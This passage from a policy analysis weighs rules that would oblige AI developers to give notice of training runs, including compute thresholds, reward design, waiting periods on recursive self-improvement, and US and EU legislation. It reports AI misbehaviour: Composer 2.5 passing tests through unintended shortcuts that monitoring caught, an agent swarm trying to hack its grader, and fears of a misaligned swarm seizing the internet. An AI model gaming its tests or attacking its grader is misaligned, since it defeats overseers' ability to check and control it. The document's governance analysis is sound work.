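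Such a small change in training is hard to cover with a notification rule. Fine-tuning a model of 32 billion parameters on 6,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a ten-millionth of the EU threshold. Formally, Betley's team did not change the objective, because the model was still learning to predict the next token. A rule broad enough to cover that run would cover nearly every fine-tuning dataset, and the harmless-data results suggest that exempting datasets that look harmless would be unsafe. Tests after training are a better way to catch such cases, and a trigger based on the objective has to be limited to larger changes.

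### Three possible rules

A rule could depend on how long a task lasts before the model earns its reward, how much of the training compute goes to reinforcement learning, or whether training rewards the model's written reasoning. The thresholds in this table are only examples, but they give quite different results for early reasoning models and a later coding model.

| Notice is due when | o1 (2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Composer 1.5 (2026) |
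|---|---|---|---|
| rewarded tasks are ten times longer than before | probably | probably | unclear |
| reinforcement learning exceeds 10% of training compute | probably not | no | yes |
| training rewards or penalises reasoning text | no | yes | yes |

A rule based on task length is closest to Cohen's concern. One of Cohen's designs, Boxed Myopic AI, is a reinforcement learner that runs in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward from the current episode. The episode ends before anyone can open the door, so the agent has no incentive to influence the world outside. The same algorithm would have that incentive if it were rewarded for next year's profits. Existing rules also help least with long tasks. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the EU's code of practice can guide a provider whose model does one harmful thing on request, but is far less helpful when an agent gradually adopts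 bad strategies over a long task.

The rule should define length by both the longest attempt the developer permits and the longest delay before the last result that affects the reward. A developer cannot always state the average length in advance, but it can state the maximum it will allow. During the training of R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, the model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands without DeepSeek setting that as a target. An attempt can also run past the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, because a model can learn to summarise its work and continue when the window fills up, as Composer 1.5 did. A limit on tokens alone would not cover delayed rewards. An agent that writes 500 words of advice and is rewarded according to sales three months later has a long horizon despite its short output.

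Requiring a notice each time the length of attempts grows tenfold would keep the number of notices low, since going from 300-token answers to 300,000-token attempts would take only three. This rule would probably have covered o1, which was trained with rewards for long reasoning, while earlier chatbots were rewarded for short replies. A fixed threshold, such as a full day's work, would have missed o1.

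A rule that requires notification once the new objective takes up 10% of training compute would have come too late for DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 GPU hours to turn its V3 model into R1, compared with about 2.8 million for V3, so the conversion took around 5% of the total. A developer may not pass 10% until a year or two after it changes its method.

Reinforcement learning's share of compute also changes for reasons unrelated to the objective. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute on pretraining and 100 on reinforcement learning, then 1,000 and 300 on its next model. Compute for reinforcement learning has tripled, but its share has fallen from 50% to 23%. The best split also depends on total compute. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the most efficient share for a model of 20 million parameters rose from 5% to 32% as compute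 increased, while larger models sometimes gained more from further pretraining. A developer could therefore cross the threshold just by choosing the most efficient split as its compute grows.

The reported share also depends on which compute the developer counts. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) separates the compute used for writing attempts, grading them and updating the model. Suppose a developer trains on one attempt in four, and a grader the same size as the model processes every attempt. For each token used in training, updating takes 6 FLOP per parameter, writing takes 8 and grading takes 8. A developer that counted only the updates could report a share of 10% when the full figure was 29%.

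Reinforcement learning's share of training also changes when it is measured in GPU hours. Epoch AI points out that experiments keep chips less busy than final training runs do, so equal spending can mean fewer operations. Chips can also sit idle during reinforcement learning while they wait for long attempts to finish. If they ran at half their pretraining speed during this stage, 17% of the GPU hours would be about 9% of the FLOP. The stages are also starting to merge. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes a method that mixes data from an earlier stage into the reinforcement learning updates, which leaves no clear boundary for calculating each stage's share.

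Rewarding or penalising what a model writes while reasoning can make that text a less reliable guide to how it reached its answer. DeepSeek disclosed that it rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, and Cursor says it trained Composer 1.5 to think only briefly on easy problems. When OpenAI released o1, it said it did not train user preferences or policy compliance into the reasoning.

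The rule would thus have required a notice for R1, whose reward made the reasoning easier to read, but not for o1, the first model of this kind. It does poorly at detecting new abilities or goals. But developers can easily apply it before a run, and recipients can use the notices to learn when to place less trust in a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. It works better as an addition to the task-length rule than as a replacement.

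### When the tasks keep changing

All three rules assume that a developer can describe a run's objective at the start. But Cursor selected and created harder tasks throughout the Composer 2.5 run, because the model began to get most of the existing ones right. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass.

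The stated objective was still to pass the tests, but the model did so in ways Cursor had not intended. In one case it recovered a deleted function signature by working out the format of a leftover cache file. In another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct part of a program. Cursor caught both with monitoring tools. A notice filed before the run could have mentioned the task of rebuilding deleted features, but it could hardly have listed these shortcuts.

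The rule could require notice when training changes in any of several broad categories that the developer fixes in advance: the field of work, the type of grader, the longest attempt and delay, and whether the reasoning text affects the reward. Requiring notice of each new task would be impractical, while treating "reinforcement learning on code" as one permanent objective would leave too many changes unreported. Under this rule, a developer would not need to give notice of new coding problems, but it would if it switched from grading by unit tests to grading by customers' payments, or increased task length tenfold, even halfway through a run.

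*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposes that designers of reinforcement learning systems document their design choices, to give regulators a record of decisions they would otherwise have no say in. These reports would supply much of the paperwork for a notification. For a language model, a report could list the categories above and the cheating found so far. The developer would have to update it during training, because a model may find more sophisticated workarounds as it becomes more capable, as Composer 2.5 did.

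## Notify when AI does the work of building the next model

For the Composer 2.5 run, Cursor chose the tasks and the rewards, and its monitoring tools caught the model's shortcuts. A company could hand most of that work to an AI system. A trigger based on automation would require a developer to notify others when AI builds the next model, whatever that model's size, design or objective.

### Why others would want to know

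In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The main worry is speed. If a company's next model takes six months to develop and each model halves the time needed for its successor, the second takes three months and the third takes six weeks. At that rate, all later models would arrive within a year of the start. Real research would hit limits long before that, because chips are scarce and training takes time. But people's checks don't speed up at the same rate. A tester who needs eight weeks to examine a model would still be working on the third when the company finished the fifth.

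In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Left unchecked, AI could advance too fast for people to understand and control it. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that a more capable swarm, if as badly misaligned, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. If a model with such faults were also training its successor, it could pass them on before anybody noticed.

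Employees had warned of this before he did, in the July 2026 petition *Pacing the Frontier*. The petition calls for an international framework and does not ask any company to stop alone. It seems to leave open what should trigger the framework, and AI taking over the work of development is an obvious candidate.

### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's November essay describes self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have used models for years to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code for filtering data. At the other end is "full RSI", in which a model builds its successor, which builds another, without human intervention or understanding. Amodei believes that AI cannot yet do this but may soon be able to, and that no company should let it.

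Amodei proposes drawing a line between these extremes with a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. During the wait, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, the part that slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Lifland (2026) quotes the proposal in full in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

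Under this rule, nobody has to decide how much automation is too much. A company only has to know when it finished training a model and whether anyone has used it for capabilities research. But the rule still depends on judging a model's ability. Anthropic's own version, a 14-day experiment, covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). On a plain reading, any advance triggers Anthropic's wait, while a company could avoid the legal one by improving its models in steps too small to be "significant". Comparing each model with the last one that had to wait would prevent this.

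Neither phrase specifies whether the frontier is the company's own or the whole industry's. A company that trails a rival can still speed up its own research with its best model yet, so its own previous best model is the better baseline for this purpose.

The pledge's timing is also vague. "After training" could mean after pretraining or after the last round of post-training, and a company can start using a version saved partway through before either is finished. The pledge covers research "aimed at" improving capabilities, so a company can presumably still use the new model for safety research. But some safety research can also improve capabilities. For example, a better method for catching wrong answers helps a safety team and also makes a better grader for the next round of reinforcement learning.

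A waiting period does not by itself notify anyone, but the developer could easily add a notice by announcing the date the wait began. Others would then know that the company could start using a stronger model in its research 14 or 60 days later. This notice would come after the run that produced the model and before the runs the model will help design. Amodei's essay also proposes that companies complete a risk assessment each time they begin training a new frontier model or deploying one internally. If companies sent those assessments to a regulator, the regulator would be notified at both points.

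Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, discusses a stricter proposal that would require a model to spend three to nine months in public use before its developer could use it for internal research. Lorica is unconvinced, because public use may not reveal the risks of giving a model access to a company's research tools and training systems. He finds short delays for safety testing more reasonable.

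### The 14 days and the postponed run

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) links commercial pressure to the gap between the 14-day wait and the recommended 60 to 90 days. Amodei said that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately working on the next generation.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will postpone it again if its safety work isn't far enough along. It moved staff to security and monitoring, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

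A rival that was holding back in return would want to hear about a developer's decision to hold back a run at least as much as about a run that went ahead. None of the triggers so far would require notice of that decision, because they all apply to runs that a developer intends to start. The rules would need to require developers that had already given notice of a run to correct its date.

### How much time a wait buys

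Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that models how fast AI could automate its own development. He thinks the waiting period is promising but too short. He assumed, generously, that a 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement. In the group's model, this delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait delayed the first by about two weeks and the second by about four.

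A six-week postponement of the pretraining run can be expensive for a company, but in the model it delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continued. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Their figures fit Lifland's, but this is only mildly reassuring because an error in the shared model would affect both. Lifland also stresses that his medians come from wide distributions.

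The delays are small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. If the new model would make research *r* times as fast, waiting *w* days sets research back by about *w*(1 − 1/*r*) days. A 60-day wait therefore loses 30 days if the new model would double the speed of research, and 10 days if it would add 20%. The wait slows a company most after a large jump, as a rule meant to limit acceleration should. But Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock point out that his proposals would not add nearly that much time.

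Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, is harsher. He allows for six more generations of Claude before Anthropic loses the ability to stop its AI, and assumes that nothing happens during each wait. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days suggests that even this was too generous.

Häggström's main objection is moral, though. Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and others will do the same. Häggström holds that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), which the blogger Scott Alexander had argued against. Amodei comes closest to replying in the November essay. He considers stopping infeasible and undesirable, because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that companies can build it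 safely, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Lifland accepts part of the worry about China but reaches a different conclusion. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, so it probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate one. He also prefers caps on the computing power companies use for AI research to rules that block models at certain levels of ability.

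Even if a 14-day wait doesn't slow development, it can still give others useful warning. In that time, recipients could ask which tests the company has run and prepare their own defences, but a serious outside examination takes longer. METR, the evaluation organisation, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic this autumn studying only how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

### The bills in Congress

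House members Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, have drafted the bill that comes closest to regulating automated research, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs' office, announced an outline of the bill on 19 November. A discussion draft followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

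Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call the bill the first to tackle recursive self-improvement directly. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development, and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that the bill could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

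The clauses give CAISI a power and leave the definitions to it. Either clause could serve as a trigger for notices. A company bound to a maximum rate of growth has to forecast before each run whether the new model will exceed it, which brings back the difficulties of predicting ability. The oversight clause concerns how the company works, which it knows in advance, but "meaningful" is hard to define. An engineer who approves 500 changes a day oversees them in some sense, but is unlikely to have understood many of them.

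The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at twice the earlier rate. If that continues, Anthropic would make as much progress in those 18 months as it would have made in three years at the earlier rate.

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar define superintelligence in two ways, both based on ability. The first definition covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". Neither definition depends on whether people or machines built the system.

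The bill would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). The headline's claim is plausible even without the list, since current models already match people on a broad range of tasks. Banning precursors lets a regulator act before a system can overpower anyone. But precursor traits have the same flaw as tests of ability when used to trigger notice before a training run, because a developer can check for them only once the model exists.

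Developers would also face a pause on advanced AI until a new federal department had set rules, and violators would risk up to 20 years in prison. If a company cannot tell where the line is, the threat of prison would make it reluctant to tell anyone that its next run might cross it.

Reason reported that in November Casar named a narrower ban, covering only recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the original bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, but Democrats take control in January. Casar's ban targets AI that builds better AI. Read literally, that may be the widest definition of all, because AI already does some of this work at every leading company.

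### Does a coding agent count?

Lorica asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count as self-improvement, and whether it would if the agent ran experiments and selected the best results. Without a clear, enforceable definition, he isn't sure what a ban would prohibit. The answers depend on which part of the work the rule singles out:

| What the AI system did | AI did some of the work | AI chose what to change | Nobody approved the result |
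|---|---|---|---|
| fixed a fault in the pipeline that an engineer pointed out | yes | no | no |
| ran 50 experiments that a researcher had listed, and picked the best | yes | partly | no |
| thought of the experiments, read the results and wrote the training plan, which a researcher signed | yes | yes | no |
| did all of that and started the run | yes | yes | yes |

A rule based on the first column would require a notice for almost every frontier run, so recipients would learn nothing about any particular run from receiving one. A rule based on the last column would cover full RSI and very little before it, which is late for a warning. The middle column is the most useful of the three. Under it, a run would require notice if a coding agent decided what the pipeline should do differently, but not if the agent only edited the pipeline on instructions.

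Lorica distinguishes an AI system that makes a bounded improvement from one that improves the process for finding further improvements. The distinction captures what people fear about RSI, but it is hard to apply. An agent that makes a common chip operation 10% faster has made a bounded improvement of the kind Amodei calls mundane. But every later experiment that uses the operation also finishes sooner, so the agent has improved the research process too.

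### Measures of automation

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest figure to collect. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its internal repositories, up from single digits before early 2025. A 50% threshold would have marked the change once and would now require notice of every run. The share can also mislead when total output grows. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. If people wrote nearly all of the code then and a fifth of it now, they are writing about 1.6 times as much as before, so AI has added to their work more than it has replaced it.

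Counting the steps that nobody approved measures human control more closely than the share of code AI wrote. A company could list the main decisions behind a model, from the choice of data to the start of the run, and report how many went ahead without a person's approval. A rise from 10 unapproved decisions out of 40 to 30 out of 40 would be a large change, even if AI wrote 80% of the code both times. But the count doesn't show how carefully people reviewed what they approved, and eightfold growth in code gives them eight times as much to review.

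Amodei's argument is about research speed-up, which has also been studied the most thoroughly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal test results, staffing and computing data, surveys and about 15 interviews. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On those figures, Anthropic without AI's help would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast.

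The estimate is imprecise, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests. It fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) relays two possible reasons for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to such tests than rivals' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

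Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers from the report that full RSI may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. That supports early notice, but METR may have missed a bottleneck, particularly since much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

A legal threshold on speed-up would lead to disputes over small differences. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that, in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Under a threshold of 2,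 a developer at 1.97 would not have to notify anyone, although nobody can measure the difference between 1.97 and 2. Speed-up also describes a company's research over many months, so it cannot show which training run crossed the threshold.

The share of experiments that AI chooses can still differ a good deal from one run to the next, since a company can leave those choices to its researchers for one model and to an AI system for the next. There is now evidence that companies have reason to switch to AI. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments to isolate the quality of the choices. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best of 24 recruited experts' attempts on each task. AI models' efficiency on this measure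 has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so models at the start of the trend were probably only about a quarter as efficient as the best experts.

*TasteVal* measures how well a model can choose experiments, and a company would have to report separately how much of that work it gives the model. The number of experiments the model chooses would be a poor measure, because an agent may run thousands of tiny ones. Weighting each experiment by the compute it uses would show who directs most of the research budget.

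Once AI chooses nearly all the experiments everywhere, this measure will no longer distinguish one run from another, just as the share of code written by AI no longer does. AI models will still differ in how good they are at research. A rule could require a company to give notice whenever it hands its research to a model at least twice as efficient at choosing experiments as the last one it gave notice of. At the current rate of doubling, a leading company would give about four notices a year. The evidence for that rate covers eight tasks and less than a year, so a regulator would need new tasks regularly. But a company can test a new model's efficiency during Amodei's waiting period, before the model has designed anything.

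## Notify on a schedule, or when a regulator decides

All the triggers so far require someone to decide in advance which differences between runs will matter. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) doubt that legislators can do this well. Developers often make a model by fine-tuning, combining, or adding software to models they already have. A strict definition of a new model would require a disclosure for every minor tweak, while a looser one could easily miss dangerous changes. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law instead require frontier companies to report regularly. The other way to avoid a fixed definition is to let officials judge which models deserve attention.

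### Covering the company

A rule based on compute must specify whether repeated work counts when a run crashes and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, and when training ends for a model that keeps learning while customers use it. A developer might also take a better architecture discovered by a model above the threshold and use it to train a model below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the second model should count because of its origins, and whether its own descendants should too. They think such questions have too many possible answers, and two American states with the same threshold could easily choose differently. Triggers based on dangerous properties, such as a tendency to deceive, have a worse flaw, because they give developers a reason not to test for those properties.

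They base their approach on bank regulation. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because what a maker does after a drug ships doesn't usually make the drug riskier. But a bank's safe product can become dangerous overnight if the bank manages itself badly, so many of the rules apply to the bank. AI developers look more like banks in this respect. A company might have one model that acts very capably on its own but knows no dangerous biology, and a weaker model that knows some. The danger comes from using them together, and neither training run would reveal it.

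The paper's sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American firms at the frontier in 2025, and they expect that group to change much more slowly than the models do. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could follow these companies because scaling up pretraining took so many scarce chips and so much energy that outsiders could see it. A company's budget should stay fairly visible even if its most important training runs become small.

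A covered developer might then have two duties. At regular intervals, it would disclose any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in models it was training, storing or deploying, and how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring "a substantial capability gain" or substantially increase the risk of severe harm. This second duty would apply whether the company called the work a new model, a change to an old one or a new form of training.

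The second duty again depends on novelty, because a developer must forecast whether a run will produce a jump in ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that measuring ability remains hard, but their approach gives a second chance to catch a mistake. A company that wrongly treats a run as minor still has to describe what it produced in the next regular report, whereas under a rule based on runs it might never mention the run at all.

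### Small companies with capable models

A month before that paper appeared, the California expert report by Bommasani and colleagues argued against general thresholds for developers, such as headcount. Such thresholds may suit other industries, but a small AI company can build a highly capable model.

Research spending is a better test than headcount, since a large retailer with a modest AI team would fall below the threshold. But it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a company could do several runs of 10²⁶ FLOP a year without spending $1 billion. Each run would cost about $140 million if an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its top speed. At the same price, the GPU hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 and R1 together would cost only about $6 million, though its whole research budget was certainly larger.

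Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They think it would still be necessary, because the leading firms would face risks of their own. A rival that wants warning of the next jump can tolerate missing models behind the frontier. A government worried about engineered pathogens would also need another measure, perhaps a separate, much lower threshold for biological models like the one in the 2023 American executive order.

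### California's mixture

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025 (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and described it as an attempt to put the expert report's recommendations into law.

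SB 53 combines a threshold for models with one for companies. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training takes more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. According to CIO Dive, Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, partly because it did not address smaller developers. The heaviest duties in SB 53 still apply only to large frontier developers.

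The duty closest to a standing notice requires a large frontier developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own frontier models internally. The developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, so they don't inform a rival company that is holding back. They also cover risks rather than training runs, so a developer could start its largest run ever and have nothing to add to the next summary until it began using the model.

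A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not define "substantially", so it again raises the question that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid.

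The model threshold also limits what the company threshold can achieve. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If California counts compute the same way, Anthropic can be a large frontier developer because of one bigger model and still owe no release report for most of the others, and the quarterly summaries would not have to cover them either. A law that applied its duties to everything a covered company builds would not have this gap.

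New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows California on which companies it covers. The two differ mainly in how they handle accidents and enforcement:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | new office in the Department of Financial Services |
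| Deadline to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California's definitions can change, but slowly. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must assess whether they still fit the technology and recommend changes to the legislature, which would have to pass them. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, how complicated that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Those are sensible criteria, and research spending would meet the first quite well, because a company usually knows its budget for the year before it knows which runs it will do. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect how California carries out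 the law to affect AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

The proposed Assure Act would place third-party auditors in major AI companies and extend California's rules to more companies and to an earlier stage, model development, according to Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*.

### The day after the report

Under a quarterly reporting schedule, a run can be nearly or completely finished before the company has to report it. A run of 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 30,000 H100s takes about 93 days, so if it begins the day after one report, it will be within a few days of finishing when the next is due. A shorter run can start and finish between reports. A 30-day round of reinforcement learning that starts at a random time has about a one in three chance of being under way on a reporting date. The next report could still describe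 the results, but by then the company may have been using the model for weeks.

Requiring companies to report planned runs largely solves the problem of runs that start between reports. Under the Commerce Department's abandoned 2024 proposal, companies would have reported each quarter on runs planned for the next six months, so a run planned for the day after a report would have been in it. A duty to send corrections would cover changes of plan. But a company can't list a run it hasn't thought of yet, and AI systems that design experiments in days will make such runs more common.

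The other drawback is volume. Ten developers reporting quarterly would send only forty reports a year, which a small office could read, but each one could be long. If a company lists 60 runs and describes them all in the same careful language, the run that matters may get one paragraph on page 48. American banks, which must report suspicious transactions, send the government more than four million such reports a year, partly because failing to file is riskier for a bank than filing too much. AI developers would face the same incentive on a smaller scale. A regulator could ask each company to name the three runs it considers most unlike its previous work and explain why. A company could make that comparison from its own records, which is much easier than writing a legal definition of novelty, and leaving out an important run would look bad later.

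### When a proxy drifts from its purpose

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, explain why fixed triggers go wrong with a general idea they call "governance misspecification". When a legislature cannot write its purpose directly into a rule, it uses a stand-in that is easier to recognise. The rule is misspecified if following it does not serve that purpose, either because it was carelessly drafted or because the technology has changed. They borrowed the idea from AI research, where a model rewarded for passing tests may find a way to pass them without doing the work.

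In 1986, for example, Congress let investigators obtain emails stored for more than 180 days without a full search warrant. Storage was expensive then, and if an old message was still on a company's server, its owner had probably abandoned it. Once storage became cheap, people kept their old messages, and the same 180-day rule exposed years of private email.

The 10²⁶ threshold has drifted much faster. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, SB 1047 used it to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and later o3-mini, which matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding and probably took far less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan's own stand-in, a billion dollars a year, would drift too. It will cover more companies as spending on AI grows, and fewer of the important ones if AI makes research cheap. They expect this drift to be slow enough for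 ordinary legislators to keep up, which seems right for the next few years but doubtful if AI takes over most of the research.

A legislature can reduce the damage by writing the purpose into the law and letting someone update the threshold that serves as a proxy for it. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the EU does both. The EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, and the Commission can amend the thresholds itself. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI, the federal testing centre, develop a capability-based definition that would change over time.

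An American agency would need clear permission from Congress to extend a definition to new kinds of training. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, and that they expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency decides questions of great economic importance. A regulator that stretched an old definition could therefore lose in court, even if everyone agreed that the new kind of training was what Congress had been worried about.

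### Letting officials choose

The EU Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII. These include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, compute, the kinds of input and output, and performance on tests, including how autonomously the model works and what tools it has. Another criterion is market impact, which the Act presumes is high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and a provider can ask it to reconsider after six months.

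The Commission could use this power to designate a reasoning model trained with little extra compute on an old base model, which the compute threshold might miss. Export officials have a similar power over goods that appear on no list. But test results and user numbers, the most informative criteria, do not exist before training, so designation mostly comes too late to give warning of a run. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP also cannot be sure whether the Commission will designate the resulting model. It could ask for a ruling in advance, as companies do with tax authorities, and the request would tell officials about the run, which is the main purpose of a notice.

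The two newer bills in Congress besides the SAFE AI Act put official review even later. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a licensing regime that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Release is an unusually clear event to regulate, but a company can train a model and use it internally for months before releasing it.

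Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original July version of the FRONTIER Act set requirements that varied with the developer's size, including independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. Lori Trahan's revised version would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations of advanced AI. The regulator could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues call this version the least prescriptive of the three bills. It would also leave stronger state laws in place, so companies would still send California their summaries. The Great American AI Act, the draft from which the original bill came, would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes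 Federal*.

Both MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act rely on independent organisations to do the checking. In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) for monitors inside the companies. A monitor who attends planning meetings could recognise an unusual run without a legal definition of one, but the law would have to let the monitor tell somebody.

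Another candidate is a self-regulatory body for the industry. A Lawfare article reports that the executive branch is actively considering one. Its rules would legally bind every frontier developer, and a developer could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The body could probably revise its triggers faster than Congress could. Critics fear that the industry would capture it or that its rules would be stifling. Someone would still have to define "frontier developer" to determine who must join.

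Discretion makes all these arrangements more adaptable but less predictable. A company that cannot foresee a decision may delay a harmless run, or lobby the official instead of changing its plans. The official's priorities may also change after an election. These problems are much smaller if the official can only ask for a notice, because answering even a mistaken request takes little work. But officials cannot ask about a run they have never heard of, so they need regular reports from developers to know where to look. For those reports to be useful, officials must also be able to ask for more information when an entry seems odd.

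## Which definitions developers can avoid without changing what they build

Regular reports are hard to avoid because they cover whatever a company does. The other triggers each depend on a definition, so a developer that doesn't want to send a notice can look for a version of its plan that falls just outside that definition.

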